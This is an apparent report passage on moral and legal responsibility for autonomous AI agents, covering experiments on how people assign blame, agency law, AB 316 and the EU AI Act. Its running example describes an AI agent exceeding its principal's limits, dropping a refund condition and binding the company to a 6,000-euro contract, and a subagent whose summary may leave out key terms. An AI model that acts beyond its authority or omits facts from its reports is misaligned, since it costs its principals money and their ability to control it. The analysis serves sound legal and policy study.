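| Brown sets the goal, and the AI chooses the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings changed greatly when the AI chose the means, but hardly at all when it also chose the goal. Participants therefore seem to have cared much more about executive autonomy than about goal autonomy. However, in the version where Brown chose the means, he asked for a crime, and the story called him "a malicious user". His bad intention may explain the high ratings just as well as the AI's lack of freedom does.

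The third experiment reversed the roles: the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The 160 participants rated the person as the greater cause in both versions. When the AI had specified the hacking, they rated the person over 80 and the AI under 60. When it had asked only for money, the ratings were over 90 and under 30, respectively. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to depart from an instruction.

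The fourth experiment, also with 160 recruits, added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had found that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both. They rated the AI about the same as in the earlier experiment but rated Brown lower, especially when the AI chose the means.

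The fifth experiment comes closest to a delegation chain. Its 160 participants read that the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When Brown had set only the goal, participants gave him an average rating of 25 as a cause, compared with 51 in the second experiment, where the AI was a single system. They rated the tool 78 and the language model 69. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, dividing the AI made little difference.

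The drop from 51 to 25 is striking because Brown made the same request in both stories. However, the two groups were recruited separately, and the later one was nearly eight years older on average, which weakens the comparison. If the effect is real, a principal may seem less responsible merely because an account of the events mentions more agents.

Such ratings can help predict how jurors, customers or employers will react to an accident. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, so these intuitions can have practical consequences. But the ratings concern one kind of fictional crime, and the people who gave them had nothing at stake and might judge differently in a real dispute.

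Carro and Lagnado also think their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still held people causally responsible when the AI chose the means. But Matthias was asking whether it would be just to hold those people responsible, and the results don't refute him, because many people can agree on an unfair judgement. The fifth experiment gives a reason for caution, since how the AI was built had no bearing on what Brown did or knew.

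The results also don't settle how common moral crumple zones are. When the AI chose the means, participants blamed it more than they blamed Brown, which seems to count against Elish's idea, but they had read exactly what each party had done. A finance department that has only a hotel invoice with the organiser's name on it knows much less.

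## How the law treats an agent's decisions

Who has to pay is a legal question, separate from who people think is to blame. In the Lisbon case, a court would have to decide whether the company owes the hotel 6,000 euros and whether it can recover the money from anyone else. Courts have long experience with these questions when a person signs a contract for someone else, but much less when a program does.

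### Authority to act for someone else

In common law countries such as the United States and Britain, the law of agency determines when one person's acts bind another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. A Restatement is a summary of case law that courts often follow, although no legislature has passed it. Agency arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. A legal agent is a person, such as a company's purchasing manager, or an organisation.

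Suppose the company had hired a human event planner and told her to ask before signing anything non-refundable. She signs the hotel's non-refundable contract without asking. Two kinds of authority determine whether the contract binds the company.

Actual authority depends on what the planner reasonably believes the company wants, given what the company has said and done. It can cover steps that nobody mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) concludes that a legal agent who chose an expensive FedEx delivery without specific instructions probably had implied authority to do so, since the matter was urgent and FedEx was commonly available. That reasoning doesn't apply to the planner, because the company expressly required it to ask first.

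Apparent authority requires the hotel to reasonably believe that the planner can act for the company, and that belief must be traceable to the company. If the company had told the hotel that the planner handles all its events, the hotel could hold the company to the contract, whatever the private instructions were. The company could then seek to recover its losses from the planner, who had a duty to stay within the authority given. If the hotel had relied only on the planner's word, there would be no apparent authority.

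Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. A company that dismisses its planner at noon may have to honour a contract the planner signs an hour later with a hotel that had no reason to suspect the dismissal. A similar problem could arise if a company blocks an AI agent's access to the mail server without telling the hotels the agent has already written to.

The rules also cover torts, which are wrongs, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim compensation even without a contract. According to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), a principal is liable for a legal agent's tort if the agent had actual authority for the act or the principal approved it afterwards. An employer is also liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. In every case the legal agent is liable too, so the victim may be able to sue both.

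Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a legal agent may appoint a subagent if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. A subagent appointed by the planner would be a legal agent of both the planner and the company. The planner would be responsible to the company for what the subagent did, including if the subagent ignored the rule about refunds.

### Why a program is not a legal agent

The workshop agent does much of what the planner would do, but it is not a legal agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that the Restatement reserves that role for people, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. A program can do neither, so it cannot owe the company a duty or pay for a breach of one. Kleinberger's (2011) agency textbook also excludes programs, even those that act as intermediaries.

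A comment in the Restatement instead describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the workshop agent's email to a hotel is the company's own email. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, allows programs, which it confusingly calls "electronic agents", to form a contract even if nobody knows about or reviews what they do.

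Legal scholars disagree about whether programs should remain outside agency law. Kolt notes that the Restatement's comment applies only "at present" and cites a single article in support. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already deals with agents who use their judgement and depart from instructions. Anthony Bellia, however, argued in 2001 that a relationship between a principal and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency.

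Simon Chesterman raises a practical objection to treating software as a legal agent. A principal is not responsible for an agent's acts that exceed both its actual and apparent authority. If the workshop agent were a legal agent, the company could sometimes escape a contract by showing that the agent had exceeded both, and the hotel could then claim only against the software, which owns nothing.

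Kolt does not apply agency law to AI agents directly but looks for principles that designers and legislators could borrow:

- A legal agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Developers could hold AI agents to the same standard.
- A legal agent must report facts that the principal would want to know. A subagent's summary that left out the hotel's refund terms would fall short.
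- A legal agent normally may not delegate unless it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. An AI agent's permission to start subagents could have similar limits.
- A principal is liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising a legal agent. A comparable rule could cover the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

Other parts of agency law fit AI agents poorly. A bonus or a fine can influence a planner, but not a program that has no use for money. Matthew Oliver points out that giving a program an interest in its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Oliver also warns that a principal's liability for torts depends on control, so an operator could reduce its liability by controlling its program less.

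Kolt would therefore divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the Lisbon case, this would make the developer and the booking firm more liable than the organiser. But it may also encourage people to sue whoever has the most money, which would be unfair if a small firm had caused most of the harm.

### Companies that blame their software

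In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, to buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required passengers to apply before the flight. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) recounts. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

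The decision is clear, but its reach is limited because the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information without signing anything.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts made by programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, programs traded at about 250 times the market price in favour of a customer, B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades, but the court found that Quoine had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had known, because B2C2's program only followed fixed rules. This approach is hard to apply to the Lisbon contract, since nobody wrote a rule telling the subagent to accept the hotel's terms.

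California has since ruled out one defence by statute. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). It covers defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", in the words reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Other defences remain:

| What a defendant might argue | Does AB 316 exclude it? |
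|---|---|
| The AI acted autonomously, so we are not liable | Yes |
| The AI did not cause the loss | No |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm | No |
| Another person or company was partly or wholly at fault | No |

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but a claimant still has to prove negligence or another legal ground for liability. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument, so the law mainly prevents the defence from developing. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence defendants can still use.

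Defendants cannot use an agent's autonomy as an excuse, but they can still argue that its behavior was unforeseeable, and more autonomous agents may be harder to predict. The success of that argument will depend largely on whether a court asks if the defendant could have foreseen the particular Lisbon contract or only that the agent would sometimes sign a bad one.

### Autonomy in European law

The EU's AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. The definition, quoted in ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), begins "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It also requires the system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions or recommendations.

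The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the phrase by citing the Act's preamble, which requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This threshold is low in practice, and Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* reports that it excludes systems that need full manual control. The workshop agent meets the threshold whether or not it has to ask before paying a deposit, and so does an ordinary chatbot.

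ICCL, an Irish civil liberties organisation, criticises the guidelines as unclear. But their vagueness about autonomy matters little for today's agents, because these agents clearly pass the threshold. The Act's heavier duties depend mainly on what a system is for.

The degree of autonomy matters more under Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard or override the system's output, and interrupt it.

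These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, left Article 14 unchanged, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as selecting job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
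| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards needed. For some products, the Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit requirements such as Article 14 where other EU law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

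An agent that books hotels is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not protect the organiser even after 2027. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that rejected job applicants, even if that agent needed a person's approval more often than the workshop agent does.

The AI Act sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, whereas the EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. Claimants must prove that a defective product caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

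The Directive covers only people, not companies, and only certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to private property, so it would not help the company recover its 6,000 euros. But if the guest with the nut allergy became ill because a defective agent had left out the warning, the guest might have a claim against the software's developer as well as the caterer.

### Guidance without legal force

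Singapore has taken a different approach with its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal governance framework devoted to agentic AI. The framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but says that agents usually have "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps toward a user's goal. This description is closer to executive autonomy than the AI Act's broad phrase is.

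The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it, decide when a person must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and inform the people who use it. Under this advice, the company would have decided before the workshop whether any agent could sign contracts.

Guidance like this is easier to revise than a statute, which is useful while agents are changing quickly. However, the company cannot sue a booking firm just for ignoring it. The guidance might still matter in court, because judges can consider official guidance and industry practice when they decide what reasonable care requires.

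### Moving liability as autonomy rises

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes that liability should shift from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of an authorised car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the system. Under an Act from 2018, an insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

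Interface divides agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, liability would begin to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers would bear more of it at level 5. Elsewhere, the brief treats users as in charge up to level 3, so it is unclear exactly where the shift would begin. Interface also suggests that level 5 agents might justify strict liability, which applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution, as it can to the owner of a dangerous chemical plant.

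The reasoning is that people should be liable for what they can control, and that users have less control over more autonomous agents. Interface also expects the rule to reward developers who add approval steps, logs and emergency stops.

But users often decide how autonomous an agent is. When the organiser dropped the deposit rule on Wednesday, the workshop agent became more autonomous on several scales, although the developer had changed nothing. If liability automatically depended on the level of autonomy, the organiser could shift liability to the developer by changing a setting. Interface recognises this danger and would keep users under a duty to choose and supervise agents carefully.

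The incentive to add approval steps could also backfire. A developer might keep an agent at a lower autonomy level by adding approval requests that users hardly read. Users would then become a moral crumple zone, legally liable as well as blamed for decisions they did not really control. Courts would have to consider whether an approval gave the user a real chance to prevent the harm.

The comparison with cars has a further weakness. A self-driving car has one task, and its developer can test it for the conditions it will face. The workshop agent could book a hotel today and negotiate an office lease tomorrow, using tools its developer has never seen. Under the 2024 Act, a self-driving car also needs authorisation before it may drive itself on public roads. Interface acknowledges that agents have no comparable system of authorisation and that cars operate in a more limited domain.

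One solution would be to define an approved domain for an agent. For example, a developer could accept liability for hotel bookings of up to 10,000 euros made through listed websites, while users would remain responsible for anything else. This would make the risk easier to test and insure, but it would also make agents less flexible, and so less useful. It would also require a reliable way to tell when an agent had left its domain.

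The insurance rule is easier to borrow, because it does not depend on a precise level of autonomy. Victims could receive compensation quickly while the companies argued about who should ultimately pay. Insurers would still have to estimate the cost of accidents across an open-ended range of tasks. British experience offers little guidance so far, because self-driving cars under the new Act were not yet on the roads when Interface published its brief in April 2025.

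### A subagent that another company runs

The Lisbon case combines most of these problems, because the subagent that accepted the hotel's contract belonged to a booking firm. Section 3.15 would give a fairly clear answer if people had done all the work, but it does not fit a chain of programs:

| Question | Human planner and human subagent | Workshop agent and the booking firm's subagent |
|---|---|---|
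| Who allowed the delegation? | The company, if it gave the planner that authority | The IT department allowed outside subagents, but nobody chose this one |
| Who answers to the company for the subagent? | The planner | The workshop agent cannot, and it is unclear whether a company takes its place |
| Can the company also sue the subagent? | Yes, if the subagent breached a duty | No, only perhaps the firm that runs it |

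The first dispute is between the company and the hotel. If a court treats the subagent as the company's instrument, the contract probably binds the company. But the subagent is also the booking firm's instrument, and the firm, as an organisation, can be a legal agent. The court would then ask what authority the firm had.

The lost instruction could also weaken the company's legal position. If the workshop agent's message to the booking firm counts as the company's statement, the company asked for a venue without mentioning any rule about refunds. The firm might claim that it reasonably believed it could accept the hotel's terms. The company's best reply would be that a request to search for a venue does not include permission to sign a 6,000-euro contract.

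If the company has to pay the hotel, it may try to recover the money from the booking firm. A legal agent owes its principal care, loyalty and disclosure, but a service provider may owe only what its contract promises. Kolt quotes a warning in the Restatement that it can be unclear whether someone is a subagent, an agent for several parties or only a service provider, and that the role can change during one transaction. The firm's terms might exclude liability for bad bookings, and the workshop agent may have accepted those terms without any person reading them.

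The company could also claim against the developer, which knew that its agent sometimes dropped conditions. If California law applied, neither firm could argue in its defense that its software had acted autonomously. Each could still blame the other, or point out that the company's IT department had allowed outside subagents to accept contracts.

For high-risk systems only, Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider and the suppliers of the system's tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The agreement does not determine who pays for a loss. The provider must also know its suppliers to make such an agreement, but an agent may find a new one in the middle of a task.

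Companies can settle some of these questions by contract even where courts have not yet settled them. Before the workshop, the IT department could have restricted the agent to subagents whose operators had agreed to ask before signing, keep records and pay for unauthorised commitments. With fewer firms to choose from, the agent might have taken longer to find a room.
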